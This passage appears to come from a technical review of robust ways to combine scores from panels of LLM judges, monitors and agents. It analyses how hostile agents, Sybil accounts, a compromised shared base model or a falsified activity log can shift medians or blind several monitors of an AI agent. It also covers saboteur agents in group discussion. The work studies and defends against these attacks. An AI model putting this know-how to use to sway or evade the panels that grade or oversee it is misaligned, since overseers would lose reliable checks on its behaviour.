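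The same formulas help to judge the rule at natural failure rates. Suppose a panel's ordinary error is about 1 point, the true score is 3, and 0.6 percent of scores turn into zeros, as on HelpSteer 2. The zeros raise the mean's error by about 0.9 percent, which is as much as using the geometric median typically adds to the error on clean data. If 3.4 percent of scores became zeros on the same scale, the mean's error would rise by about 5 percent, while the geometric median's would rise by about 1.5 percent in addition to its usual extra error. The geometric median would then be the better choice, unless the developer removed the unreadable scores.

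Any robust rule also works best when judges fail independently. If each of nine judges fails independently 30 percent of the time, the chance that most of them fail on a given answer is 9.9 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for a panel of three. If all the judges fail on the same answers, that chance stays at 30 percent however large the panel is. Joint failure is plausible, because a prompt that one model refuses, or one in a language it handles badly, may well affect other models too. Acharya and colleagues injected corruption separately for each judge, so their tests do not cover joint failure.

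### The guarantee for correlated judges

Acharya and colleagues do have a theorem for judges that tend to be wrong together. It combines the geometric fact above with a bound on the probability that enough judges are close to the truth. The geometric median then stays within a stated distance of the truth with probability at least

1 − 1/(b² × n)

Here n is the effective number of judges, calculated from how strongly the judges' successes are correlated. A judge succeeds when its scores fall within a chosen distance of the reference scores. The user of the theorem picks the margin b, which must be less than 1/2 minus the share of bad scores. The distance stated in the theorem increases with b and grows without limit as b approaches that ceiling.

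Since b is below 1/2, b² is below 1/4, and the expression is positive only if the effective number of judges, n, is greater than 4. With any correlation of 0.25 or more, n cannot exceed 4, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a panel of any size. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53. At 0.45, n can never exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2, so the lower bound on the probability is always below −0.8, which is uninformative because no probability is negative. Kohli's nine judges counted as about two, which is also well below the required number.

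Acharya and colleagues concede that three judges with an effective number of about 1.5 are too few for a tight bound with high probability, whatever rule combines them. They suggest that the theorem becomes informative for 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 and a margin of 0.2. But those judges have an effective number between 3.6 and 4.4, which puts the theorem's lower bound on the probability below −4. Elsewhere in the paper, they still describe the guarantee for panels of three as non-trivial.

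The guarantee would be weak for small panels even if the judges were independent. The theorem for independent judges replaces the expression above with 1 − exp(−Nb²/2), where N is the number of judges. With three judges and 30 percent of scores bad, b must be below 0.2, so the guaranteed probability is below 6 percent.

The stated distance is also very large. With 30 percent of scores bad, five attributes and a margin of 0.1, it is about 17 times a good judge's noise on one attribute. On HelpSteer 2, a typical judge was about 0.9 points off per attribute. If that is mostly noise, the stated distance from the truth is about 15 points, although no two sets of valid scores can be more than 8.9 points apart. Tighter constants would reduce the distance but would not make the probability positive for correlated judges.

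Adding judges does not reduce the stated distance. The abstract of the conference version, *RoPoLL*, gives an error that shrinks with the square root of the panel's size. In the longer version, Acharya and colleagues call that claim incorrect and note that the error in their experiments levelled off as the panel grew.

The geometric median may still work well, but the case for it rests on the geometric fact and the experiments, and both depend on most of the panel being sound.

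### How often the choice changes a score

Choosing the median over the mean can change the reported grades even when no judge has failed. With three scores, the mean differs from the median by a third of the difference between the two gaps separating neighboring scores. If the scores are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.4, so the mean is 0.1 higher than the median. The mean and median agree when the outer scores are equally far from the middle one, however large that distance is.

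The gaps are often unequal in *DLawBench*'s scores for legal consultations. Scores range from 0 to 1. On the two criteria that call for the most professional judgment, whether the model asked the right questions and whether its memo addressed the right legal issues, using the mean would change more than half of the scores by over 0.05. On the other criteria, it would change 26 to 31 percent of scores by that much. The average change is between 0.035 and 0.066, depending on the criterion.

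These are scores for single consultations. The published ranking averages many of them for each model, so upward and downward changes partly cancel and the ranking may change much less. *DLawBench* does not report what the ranking would be under the mean.

Some models in the ranking also have less protection than others from an outlying judge. The judges are GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of them scores models from its own company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models therefore have only two judges, whose scores *DLawBench* averages. The median of two scores is the same as their mean, so a judge that is too strict by 0.2 lowers the result by 0.1. With three judges, the median usually limits the effect of one strict judge to the gap between the other two.

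Eight of the 26 ranked models have two-judge panels, including the entire top five. Claude Opus 4.7 is fifth in legal reasoning with 0.440, ahead of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which has three judges and scores 0.435. Switching rules would change a single consultation's legal-reasoning score by an average of 0.038, much more than the 0.005 gap between these models. The difference between their panels could also account for the gap.

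## A hostile minority among the agents

Hostile agents choose their estimates to mislead and can all push in the same direction, whereas an agent that fails by accident returns a bad estimate regardless of what the others report. If fewer than half of the agents are hostile, the median stays within the range of the honest agents' estimates. That range can be wide, though, and hostile agents can influence where in it the median falls.

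### How far a minority can move the median

Suppose three of eleven agents are hostile and report very high numbers. The median is the sixth lowest of the eleven reports. Because the hostile reports are all at the top, it is also the sixth lowest of the eight honest reports, at about their 69th percentile instead of the 50th.

The general formula follows from counting. Half of all N reports lie below the median, if the median report itself counts as half below and half above. When m agents are hostile and report high, every report below the median is honest. So N/2 of the N − m honest reports lie below it, and the median falls at this percentile of the honest reports:

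N/(2(N − m))

If h is the hostile share of the panel, this equals 1/(2(1 − h)). Hostile agents that report low move the median equally far below the middle. If the honest reports follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the median moves by about

σ × Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − h)))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations from the centre.

| Hostile share of the panel | Percentile of the honest reports | Shift in standard deviations |
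|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.6 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 71.4 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 0.97 |
| 45% | 90.9 | 1.34 |
| 49% | 98.0 | 2.06 |

A small hostile minority therefore shifts the median only a little, but the shift grows quickly as the minority's share approaches half. For a given share, the size of the panel makes almost no difference. Three hundred hostile agents among 1,100 move the median about as far as three among eleven, so adding agents helps only if it lowers the hostile share.

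The shift is also proportional to the spread of the honest reports. If that spread comes entirely from run-to-run noise, a developer can halve both the spread and the shift by having each agent report the average of four runs.

The mean and the trimmed mean do worse than the median in this example. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, the honest reports centre on 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the three hostile agents report 100. The median of the eleven reports rises by 4.7 points on average, and the mean by 13.6. A trimmed mean that drops three reports from each end rises by 5.5, because it removes the three lowest honest reports along with the three hostile ones and averages only the five highest honest reports.

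A shift within the honest range can also change a verdict. One of the worked examples in *No-Harm-Jury* shows this, contrary to the paper's claim that two adversarial jurors out of five cannot change a verdict. Five jurors scored the informational harm of a model's answer to a question about a girl who fell ill after a trip to Indonesia. Their scores were 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70. The median of 0.60 was above the threshold of 0.4, so the system classified the answer as critical. If two of the four jurors above the threshold had reported 0 instead, the median would have been 0.30, and the answer would have passed because no other type of harm came near the threshold.

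In another example, no juror gave the answer more than 0.30 for any type of harm. Two jurors reporting 1 could raise a median to at most 0.30, so they could not have changed that verdict. In general, when a verdict depends on whether the median exceeds a threshold, the honest agents on the right side must outnumber those on the wrong side by more than the number of hostile agents to keep the verdict correct. Eight honest agents can therefore withstand three hostile ones if they split six to two, but not if they split five to three.

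*No-Harm-Jury* also makes it easier to flag a harmless answer than to hide a harmful one. It scores seven types of harm, and one median at or above the threshold is enough for a critical verdict. Hostile jurors who want an answer flagged can therefore concentrate on whichever type of harm most divides the honest jurors, but to hide a harmful answer they must bring every median below the threshold.

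A simulation of a larger committee gives weaker evidence. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) simulates 25 certifiers, which can be automated detectors or human reviewers, watching 4,000 computer users for data theft. Each certifier recommends one of four responses, from no action to suspending the user's access, and the system uses the median recommendation for users at medium risk. The median always stayed within the range of the honest certifiers' recommendations, but the system acted against 28.3 percent of malicious users before they stole data when three certifiers were hostile and 17.5 percent when nine were.

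The formula predicts such a loss, because if nine certifiers recommend no action, the median is the fourth most lenient of the sixteen honest recommendations. But each simulation has only five malicious users and the timing results cover ten runs, so the difference is only a few users and could be chance. The average delay between the theft and the system's response was even slightly shorter with nine hostile certifiers, at 0.40 days compared with 0.55.

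### Ten estimators, up to five of them hostile

Wang (2026) measured the effect more directly in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*. Ten agents estimated the probability of an event, such as an attack on a computer network, and the system raised an alarm if the aggregate exceeded a threshold. Wang replaced some of the agents with hostile ones that always reported a low probability. Most of the experiments used conventional classifiers rather than language models, but the combining rules work the same way for both.

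The table shows the percentage of real events that each rule missed. The second column, calculated from the formula above, shows where the median falls among the honest reports.

| Hostile agents | Percentile of the honest reports | Median | Trimmed mean | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 44 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 38 | 19.4 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 29 | 27.6 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
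| 5 | below all | 92.6 | 84.5 | 64.6 |

With three hostile agents, the median is still within the range of the honest reports, but it misses more than twice as many events as with no hostile agents. It now lies halfway between the second and third lowest of the seven honest reports, so the system misses an event if the two or three most doubtful honest agents give it a low probability, even when the others are nearly certain.

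Five hostile agents are exactly half of the panel, so the guarantee no longer applies. The median is then halfway between the highest hostile report and the lowest honest one. With hostile reports near 0 and Wang's default threshold of 0.5, the system raises an alarm only if every honest agent is almost certain.

The trimmed mean did slightly better than the median at this point, probably because it only requires the three lowest honest reports to be close to 1 on average, while the median requires the lowest one to be close to 1. This assumes that the trimmed mean drops two reports from each end, as in another of Wang's tests, and so averages those three honest reports with three hostile ones.

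### Weights learned from past behaviour

The rule that missed the fewest events, which Wang calls VCG, is a mean weighted by how much each agent has contributed to past decisions. In the version that keeps learning, all agents start with equal weights. Once the outcome of a question is known, the system recalculates the aggregate without each agent in turn. An agent loses weight if the decision would have been better without it and gains weight if the decision would have been worse.

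Suppose seven honest agents give an attack a probability of 0.7, three hostile agents give it 0, and the threshold is 0.5. The mean is 0.49, so the system misses the attack. Removing one hostile agent would have raised the mean to 0.54, enough to catch the attack, while removing one honest agent would have lowered it to 0.47, so only the hostile agents lose weight. Wang penalizes a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each hostile agent's weight shrinks by a factor of e. The same ten reports would then produce a weighted mean of 0.60.

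Learned weights have a smaller advantage over the median than it appears from the table, because they already missed fewer events when no agent was hostile. With three hostile agents, misses rose by similar factors under all three rules, 2.1 for the learned weights, 2.2 for the median and 2.4 for the trimmed mean.

The results also leave out false alarms. The learned weights are chosen with a much larger penalty for misses than for false alarms, so they may catch more events by raising more alarms. This happened in another of Wang's tests, which combined four classifiers with four language-model agents and had no hostile members. The learned weights missed 29.6 percent of attacks, compared with 38.4 percent for the median, but their false alarm rate was 13.1 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the median. A developer could also catch more attacks by keeping the median and lowering the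 threshold. Comparing the rules at the same false alarm rate would show which is better.

The learned weights did much better in Wang's second experiment with hostile agents, which used network-intrusion data. When five of the ten agents always reported 0.01, the learned weights missed 1.6 percent of attacks, the median 26.8 percent and the trimmed mean 21.6 percent. When six agents inverted their estimates, the learned weights missed 1.7 percent and the median 97.3 percent.

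The two experiments probably differ in their results because the weights were learned from different data. Wang describes the weights in one place as learned from honest training data, and in another as based on a record in which a hostile agent scores badly and loses nearly all its weight. The second description fits the network-intrusion results, since a weighted mean could hardly stay accurate with six inverted estimates out of ten unless the weights already discounted them. It does not fit the first experiment, because if the three hostile agents had lost nearly all their weight, the seven honest agents would have made the decisions and misses should not have doubled.

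The method therefore needs a record of past questions with reliable outcomes, on which each agent behaved as it will behave later. An agent that answers honestly until an important question comes up would gain influence from such a record. A single agent's influence can be large. In Wang's panel of eight classifiers and language models, a language model that reasons step by step received 40 percent of the weight, although only one other agent was less accurate on its own. It was valuable because it caught attacks that the classifiers missed.

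If the agent with the most weight turned hostile and reported 0, the other seven would need a weighted average above 0.84 to push the aggregate over 0.5. With equal weights, they would need an average above only 0.57. An attacker who knows the weights would therefore compromise the agent with the most weight.

Updating the weights after every question does not solve this problem, because the hostile agent loses weight only after it has done the damage. Wang's guarantee for the updating version covers only the total loss over many questions. With ten agents and 1,000 questions, each with a loss between 0 and 1, it allows the total to exceed that of the best fixed weights by up to 96, so it does not rule out a single disastrous decision.

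Updating the weights can also fail when many agents are hostile. Suppose six hostile agents report 0 and four honest agents report 0.9. The mean is 0.36, and removing any one hostile agent raises it only to 0.40, which is still a miss. No agent therefore loses weight if the system counts only wrong decisions. In the network-intrusion experiment, the learned weights missed every attack when six agents always reported 0.01.

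A weighted median would limit the damage from one influential agent. The code for *No-Harm-Jury* includes a prototype, though the reported runs did not use it. The prototype sorts the scores, adds up their weights from the lowest score, and picks the score at which the total reaches half. The result stays within the range of the honest agents' scores as long as hostile agents hold less than half of the weight. A hostile agent with 40 percent could therefore not push the result outside that range by itself, but it could still move the result a long way within it.

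### One hostile agent between two camps

The formula for normally distributed reports assumes that many honest reports lie near the middle. If the honest reports form two separate groups instead, a single hostile agent can move the median across the whole gap between them.

Suppose four agents that run on one base model report 20, four that run on another report 80, and a ninth agent is hostile. If the hostile agent reports 0, the median, which is the fifth lowest report, is 20, and if it reports 100, the median is 80.

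| Rule | Hostile agent reports 0 | Hostile agent reports 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 80 |
| Mean | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| Trimmed mean, one off each end | 45.7 | 54.3 |

In every case here, the combined estimate stays within the range of the honest reports, but that range is 20 to 80, so this guarantee rules out very little. The trimmed mean is the most stable of the three rules because dropping one report from each end removes the hostile report and, unlike the median, it doesn't rely on the middle report alone.

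The hostile agent can set the median to any number between 20 and 80 by reporting that number. A check for outliers would not detect a report of 35, for example, because it lies between the two groups and looks like a compromise.

Such groups are plausible when a panel has many agents but few base models. On Fermi problems, for example, repeated runs of one model typically differed from their own centre by much less than that centre differed from the truth. Two models, each with a different error shared across its runs, could easily produce two clusters with few reports in between. A developer should therefore look at the distribution of reports before using the median, and treat a wide gap in the middle as a reason to investigate the question.

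Combining the reports within each base model first, and then averaging across models, helps against some attacks but makes others worse. If the hostile agent runs on the first model, that model's five reports are 20, 20, 20, 20 and 0. Their median is still 20, so the average across the two models is 50 and the hostile agent has no effect. But if the hostile agent runs on a third model, its report gets the same weight as a whole model's. The average across models is then 33.3 if it reports 0 and 66.7 if it reports 100, a wider range than under the plain mean. This method therefore suits panels in which the developer chooses the base models and an attacker can reach only individual agents.

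### Counting points of failure

One attack may work on every agent that shares a base model, so the number of agents is a poor measure of a panel's safety. A better measure is the smallest number of separate failures that would affect at least half of the panel.

Suppose that each base model independently has a 5 percent chance of being compromised and that every agent running on a compromised model is hostile. The table shows the chance that a panel of nine agents has a hostile majority.

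| Base models behind the nine agents | Failures needed for a hostile majority | Chance of a hostile majority |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all nine | 1 | 5% |
| One model for five, two others for two each | 1 | 5% |
| Three models for three each | 2 | 0.7% |
| Nine different models | 5 | 0.003% |

The second panel uses three base models but is no safer than the first, because one model runs a majority of the agents. Spreading the agents evenly over the same three models cuts the risk by a factor of seven, but there is still a 14 percent chance that exactly one of the models is compromised. If that happens, the median stays within the range of the honest reports, but the three hostile agents out of nine can move it to the 75th percentile of that range's reports.

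When agents are weighted, the same count applies to their shares of the weight. In Wang's mixed panel, all four language-model agents ran on DeepSeek V4-Pro with different prompts, and together they received 60 percent of the weight. If someone compromised that model and all four agents reported 0, the aggregate could not exceed 0.40, so the system would miss every attack at a threshold of 0.5. A weighted median would also miss every attack, because it would be 0. A developer who uses learned weights could prevent this by limiting each base model's total weight to well under half.

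Different base models do not help if all the agents read the same manipulated document. Suppose the nine agents with nine different models all rely on one source, which has a 1 percent chance of having been manipulated in a way that misleads every model. The chance of a misled majority rises from 0.003 percent to about 1 percent. A manipulated document can mislead all the models even if their past errors had a low correlation.

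Nagaraj and Lee give three hypothetical examples of this problem in systems that monitor AI agents:

- several monitors of a coding agent read the same activity log, so one falsified log blinds them all;
- several monitors of a trading agent rely on the same market data;
- several monitors of a customer-service assistant read the same model output.

Panels of judges have a similar weakness, since every judge reads the answer being graded. Text in the answer that sways one judge may also sway the others, and the answer's author may benefit from a high score.

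Giving groups of agents different sources reduces this risk. If nine agents rely on three independent sources, three agents to each, one manipulated source misleads only a third of the panel. But each agent then sees less of the evidence, which may make the honest reports less accurate and more widely spread. The sources must also be independent, because if all three are news articles based on the same false press release, that release can mislead the whole panel.

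The simulated committee of 25 certifiers has this problem, since all of them judge users from the same activity records. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* also tests another safeguard, which adjusts each certifier's risk score to lie within 0.05 of the system's own estimate and then averages the scores. Even if all 25 certifiers were hostile, the average would stay within 0.05 of that estimate. But the estimate comes from the same activity records, so falsified records would distort it too. The limit also prevents honest certifiers from correcting a badly wrong estimate.

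Protection against hostile agents has another drawback, which Nagaraj and Lee describe as a conflict between robustness and diversity. Monitors are most useful together when they see different things, but a warning from only one of them has little effect on the median. If one of nine monitors watches network traffic and only it can see data leaving the system, its high score moves the median no more than an equally high false score from a hostile agent would.

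For users in its highest risk category, the insider-threat system replaces the median with the most severe recommendation, so a single well-informed certifier can suspend access. However, this also lets a single hostile certifier suspend any user in that category.

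## Open networks of evaluators and agents that confer

In the panels described so far, a developer chose the agents. In an open network, anyone can connect a machine that runs a model, and the members score one another's answers, sometimes for payment. Nobody can be sure how many evaluators are hostile, how many people run them or which base models they use. These networks rely on scores because it is still too slow and expensive to prove cryptographically that a remote machine ran a large model correctly.

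### Picking an answer without a leader

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes a network called DecentLLMs with two groups of agents, workers and evaluators. Each worker answers the user's question. The evaluators score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, and send their scores to one another. Each evaluator then computes the geometric median of the scores for each answer and picks the answer that ranks highest. Because all the evaluators use the same scores, they choose the same answer without a leader.

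In earlier systems, a leader proposed one answer and the other agents voted on it. A hostile leader could waste a round, and a mediocre answer could pass if enough voters had worse ones. In simulations, DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to settle on an answer regardless of how many agents were hostile, while the leader-based systems took longer with each consecutive hostile leader.

On 100 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a system that needs a two-thirds vote and 50 percent for one that needs a simple majority. However, Jo and Park did not run those two systems. They assumed that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still win the vote. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under the majority rule. A leader chosen at random would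 often propose a better answer.

Jo and Park also tested hostile evaluators on a single question. One hostile worker inserted advertisements into its answer and changed some of the numbers. Each hostile evaluator gave that answer full marks and every other answer zero. With eight honest evaluators and six hostile ones, DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer. With a seventh hostile evaluator, it chose the hostile worker's answer, although most of the evaluators were still honest.

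The paper prints the honest evaluators' total scores for this question, so we can try other rules on them. The mean would have chosen a correct answer with up to five hostile evaluators. The ordinary median of the total scores would have done so with seven, because the lowest honest score for the best answers was 66 and the highest honest score for the hostile worker's answer was 39. The geometric median probably failed earlier because the seven hostile evaluators all pulled towards one point, while the eight honest ones pulled in slightly different directions and partly cancelled out.

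An attacker could do much better by promoting a plausible wrong answer. One honest worker had given a wrong answer that scored nearly as well as the best correct ones. If a single hostile evaluator had given that answer 100 and every other answer 0, it would have had the highest mean and the highest median of the nine total scores, with a median of 85 against 84 for the best correct answers.

DecentLLMs assumes that most agents in each group are honest. Each agent has its own cryptographic key, but the protocol doesn't limit how many keys one person can hold. A majority of agents could therefore belong to one operator or run on the same base model.

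### How scores set payments

Proof of Quality is a scheme for paying the members of such a network. In the version that Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, the network picks a few evaluators at random for each job, three by default, and they score the worker's output from 0 to 10. The worker's payment rises with the aggregate score and falls with the running cost of its model. There is a penalty for scores below a threshold and a capped bonus for output that is both good and cheap. Each evaluator earns

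α × (1 − |own score − aggregate|/10) − β × cost

where α and β set the size of the reward and of the charge for cost. Evaluators therefore earn more by agreeing with the aggregate, which can be a motive to misreport.

Tian and colleagues simulated the scheme with five small open models that answered 200 reading questions and summarised 200 news articles. The five evaluators were small models that measured how closely each output resembled a reference answer. A working network would have no reference answer, so its evaluators would probably be less accurate.

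Without any attack, the median had a correlation of 0.75 with output quality, measured by word overlap with the reference. The correlation was 0.73 for the trimmed mean and 0.58 for the mean. The best of the five evaluators reached 0.75 alone, but another tended to give better outputs lower scores, with a correlation of −0.49. The median's advantage came largely from reducing the effect of this one broken evaluator, which a developer could have found and removed by testing it first.

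The simulated attackers added random noise to their scores, raised every score by a fixed amount (boosting), lowered every score by a fixed amount (sabotage), or made large changes in either direction on only some jobs. The table shows how much the workers' average payment changed when four of the five evaluators were hostile.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
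| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Sabotage | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Boosting | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The trimmed mean matches the median because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one. With four hostile evaluators out of five, every sample of three contains at least two of them, so the median's robustness guarantee did not apply. The mean did slightly better under sabotage and boosting, probably because an honest evaluator in the sample always had a third of the weight. The small changes in the first two rows are weak evidence of robustness under any rule, since overpayments and underpayments to individual workers cancel out in the average.

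Adaptive weighting was meant to reduce the influence of evaluators that often disagree with the aggregate, but it behaved almost exactly like the mean. An evaluator loses weight only when its score is more than 5 points from the aggregate on the 10-point scale. Otherwise it gains weight, up to a cap. Honest evaluators were typically 1 or 2 points off, so they gained weight, but so would a hostile evaluator that shifts its scores by 3 points. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that most weights can drift up to the cap, where they no longer distinguish between evaluators.

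Sampling three of the five evaluators for each job can also let a hostile minority control the median. If two of the five are hostile, three of the ten possible samples contain both, so they control the median on 30 percent of jobs. Using all five every time would prevent this, but each job would need five evaluations instead of three.

### One operator with many accounts

The attacks on Proof of Quality involve a fixed share of hostile evaluators, and Tian and colleagues leave out attackers who open more accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls opening more accounts a Sybil attack, in which one agent poses as many, and traces the idea to a 2002 paper by John Douceur.

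Suppose ten operators run one evaluator each, and one of them is hostile. If the hostile operator opens ten more accounts, it holds 11 of the 20 and controls the median. Even five extra accounts would move the median to the 83rd percentile of the honest scores. An attacker can also gain a majority without extra accounts by compromising a base model that most of the operators use. Most operators can therefore be honest while an attacker controls most of the scores.

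If the network can tell which accounts belong to the same operator, it can take the median of each operator's scores and then the median of those medians. Yan and Chen (2020), in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces*, prove that this rule is strategyproof for agents that each hold several true values and want the result to be close to all of them. This holds even if agents repeat or hide some of their values. If the rule cannot tell which values come from the same agent, the only strategyproof rules are those that always return the same number, whatever the agents report.

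It is difficult to check who runs each account in a network that anyone can join anonymously. Bittensor, an open network that already pays people to run and evaluate models, instead gives evaluators influence in proportion to their stake, the amount of the network's currency they have committed. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), it computes a stake-weighted median and cuts back scores far from it. Splitting the same stake among a hundred accounts brings no extra influence. The scheme is designed to resist collusion by evaluators with up to half of the stake, so it relies on honest evaluators holding most of the stake, but a single wealthy operator could hold a majority.

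*Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network that looks for accounts that support one another. It counts how often each account ranks another in the top half, which would happen about half the time by chance, and gives less weight to pairs that exceed that rate by a wide margin. But honest evaluators will also rank an account highly if its answers are consistently good, so the threshold has to allow for differences in quality. An attacker can also stay below the threshold by supporting its own accounts only on the jobs that matter most.

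Removing reports that look alike is not a reliable alternative. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of two sources that are each right 70 percent of the time and both report yes. The probability of yes is 70 percent if the second report is a copy of the first, and 84.5 percent if the two are independent. The reports are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only their content can give the right probability in both.

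Bara also had a small Claude model estimate a company's revenue from invented memos. When 32 reports all came from one memo and the combining rule treated them as independent, intervals that should have contained the true figure 95 percent of the time did so only 26 percent of the time. In another test, a program compared the wording of reports to try to group those that shared a source. Changing how the reports were presented changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04. These tests involved no deception, so duplicate evidence can be a problem even when every report is honest.

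A network can also make it hard to change an existing result. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes voting rules that keep the status quo unless a large majority wants to change it, and reports that they can work when up to a third of the voters are fake. If a third are fake and at least half of the real voters oppose a change, its supporters have at most two thirds of the votes, so requiring more than two thirds stops the fake voters from forcing it through. A third is the limit because the real voters then make up only two thirds of the total, and with any more fake voters they could not change anything on their own.

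### When agents read one another's answers

Agents may also read one another's answers and revise their own before the final vote. The median's guarantee assumes that hostile agents cannot influence honest reports. If seven honest agents report about 50 and two hostile ones report 100, the median is about 50. If the hostile agents then persuade three of the honest agents to report 90, the median becomes 90. This is still within the range of the honest agents' final reports, but the hostile agents have widened that range.

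Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose a method called Self-Anchored Consensus to limit this influence. Each agent answers the question, rates its own answer from 0 to 1, and then repeats four steps:

1. It sends its answer to the agents it is connected to, its neighbours.
2. It works through the question again and rates each neighbour's answer.
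3. Among the answers it rates below its own, it discards the lowest-rated, up to a fixed number F.
4. It reads the remaining answers with its ratings and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

Discarding answers this way resembles a trimmed mean, except that it removes the answers that seem least likely to be correct rather than the most extreme ones. Each agent rates the answers itself because a hostile agent could claim to be certain. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relied on agents' self-reported confidence.

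The method also requires that no reliable agent have more than F neighbours that are hostile or often wrong. The network must have enough connections that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. Otherwise, discarding F answers could cut the groups off from each other, and they might settle on different answers. Lee and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a reliable agent never keeps an answer that it rates below all the reliable agents' answers. This guarantee is only about the agent's ratings, and an agent can give a convincing wrong answer a high rating.

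Most tests used seven agents: four strong, two weak and one hostile. The test on HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, used four strong agents and three hostile ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with ranges across different patterns of connections.

| Problems and strong model | Strong agents before | Strong agents after | Vote of non-hostile agents | Same vote with CP-WBFT |
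|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o-mini | 77–81 | 77–80 | 78–79 | 38–49 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68 | 71–72 | 73–75 | 47–50 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78 | 67–70 | 77–83 | 0 |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 93 | 93 | 10 |

Self-Anchored Consensus did far better than CP-WBFT, but a fairer comparison is with agents that do not confer. On HMMT-25, all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every problem correctly before they read anyone else's answer. A plain vote among the seven agents would therefore have been right every time, and conferring lowered this to 93 percent. On the 100 MATH problems, the final vote was about as accurate as one GPT-4o-mini agent working alone. Conferring helped on MATH-500, where the weak agents' accuracy rose from about 43 percent to between 55 and 60 percent. Seven agents need 91 model calls to confer for six rounds, compared with seven for a plain vote.

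In the simulated attack, hostile agents sent a weak model's answer to a different question and claimed to be certain of it. An agent that checks the answer should reject it easily, so the tests do not show how well the method works against a plausible argument for a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues also note that the method can fail without an attacker, because an overconfident agent may rate its correct neighbours poorly, discard their answers and stay wrong.

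### Diluting the saboteur and the expert

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied agents that talked freely, with no such filter. Teams of four held four rounds of discussion and then voted. In one exercise, borrowed from research on human teams, each team ranked 15 items by how much they would help it survive after a crash landing on the moon. The error was the sum of the distances between each item's position in the team's ranking and in NASA's.

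When only one agent received NASA's reasoning, that agent alone had an average error of 14.8, but its team's error was 25.4, even though the prompt identified the expert and included an instruction to start from its ranking. When all four agents received NASA's reasoning, the team's error was 16.2, so discussion did little harm by itself. The gap between team and expert grew as team size increased from two to eight agents. In the transcripts, agents often suggested splitting the difference with the expert, and teams that did this more tended to do worse. Such a compromise resembles a mean that includes the expert's view as one among several.

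In a separate test, one agent received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to make the team do badly. The team's error barely changed. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. This is plausible, but the test had only three runs per condition, and the other agents may easily doubt a ranking that is wrong about everything. None of the teams had an expert, so the test does not show whether a team can listen to an expert and resist a saboteur at the same time.

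Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models on five benchmarks, with 100 questions from each.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 73.5% |

The paper's main result is that teams fall short of their experts by 6 to 41 percent. The baseline is an ideal team that gives a correct answer whenever any member has one, which would require the answer key. Compared with the best single model, the teams lost 2 points or less on four benchmarks and about 10 on MATH-500.

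Discussion also beat a vote without discussion on all five, although with 100 questions the smaller gains could be due to chance. The largest gain was on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 scored 29 percent alone and the other three models scored between 12.5 and 15. In a plain vote, the other models mostly outvoted GPT-5 when it was right, and discussion recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Conferring can therefore be less accurate than asking the strongest model alone, but a plain vote can be even less accurate.

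### The agent that saw the decisive evidence

An honest agent may also disagree with the rest because it knows something they don't. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) makes this point about specialist agents that each see a different part of the evidence. In its tests, the specialists passed what they knew to a coordinator, which wrote the answer. Removing one essential specialist changed 10 of 21 previously correct answers.

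A median can have much the same effect as removing the specialist. Suppose nine agents estimate the probability that a company will recall a product. Eight have read only public documents and say 0.1, while the ninth has also read an internal test report and says 0.9. The median is 0.1, and so is the trimmed mean with one estimate dropped from each end. The mean is 0.19, which is hardly better. As with the monitor that alone sees data leaving a system, a hostile agent could send the same estimate, so no rule that uses only the numbers can distinguish it from the specialist.

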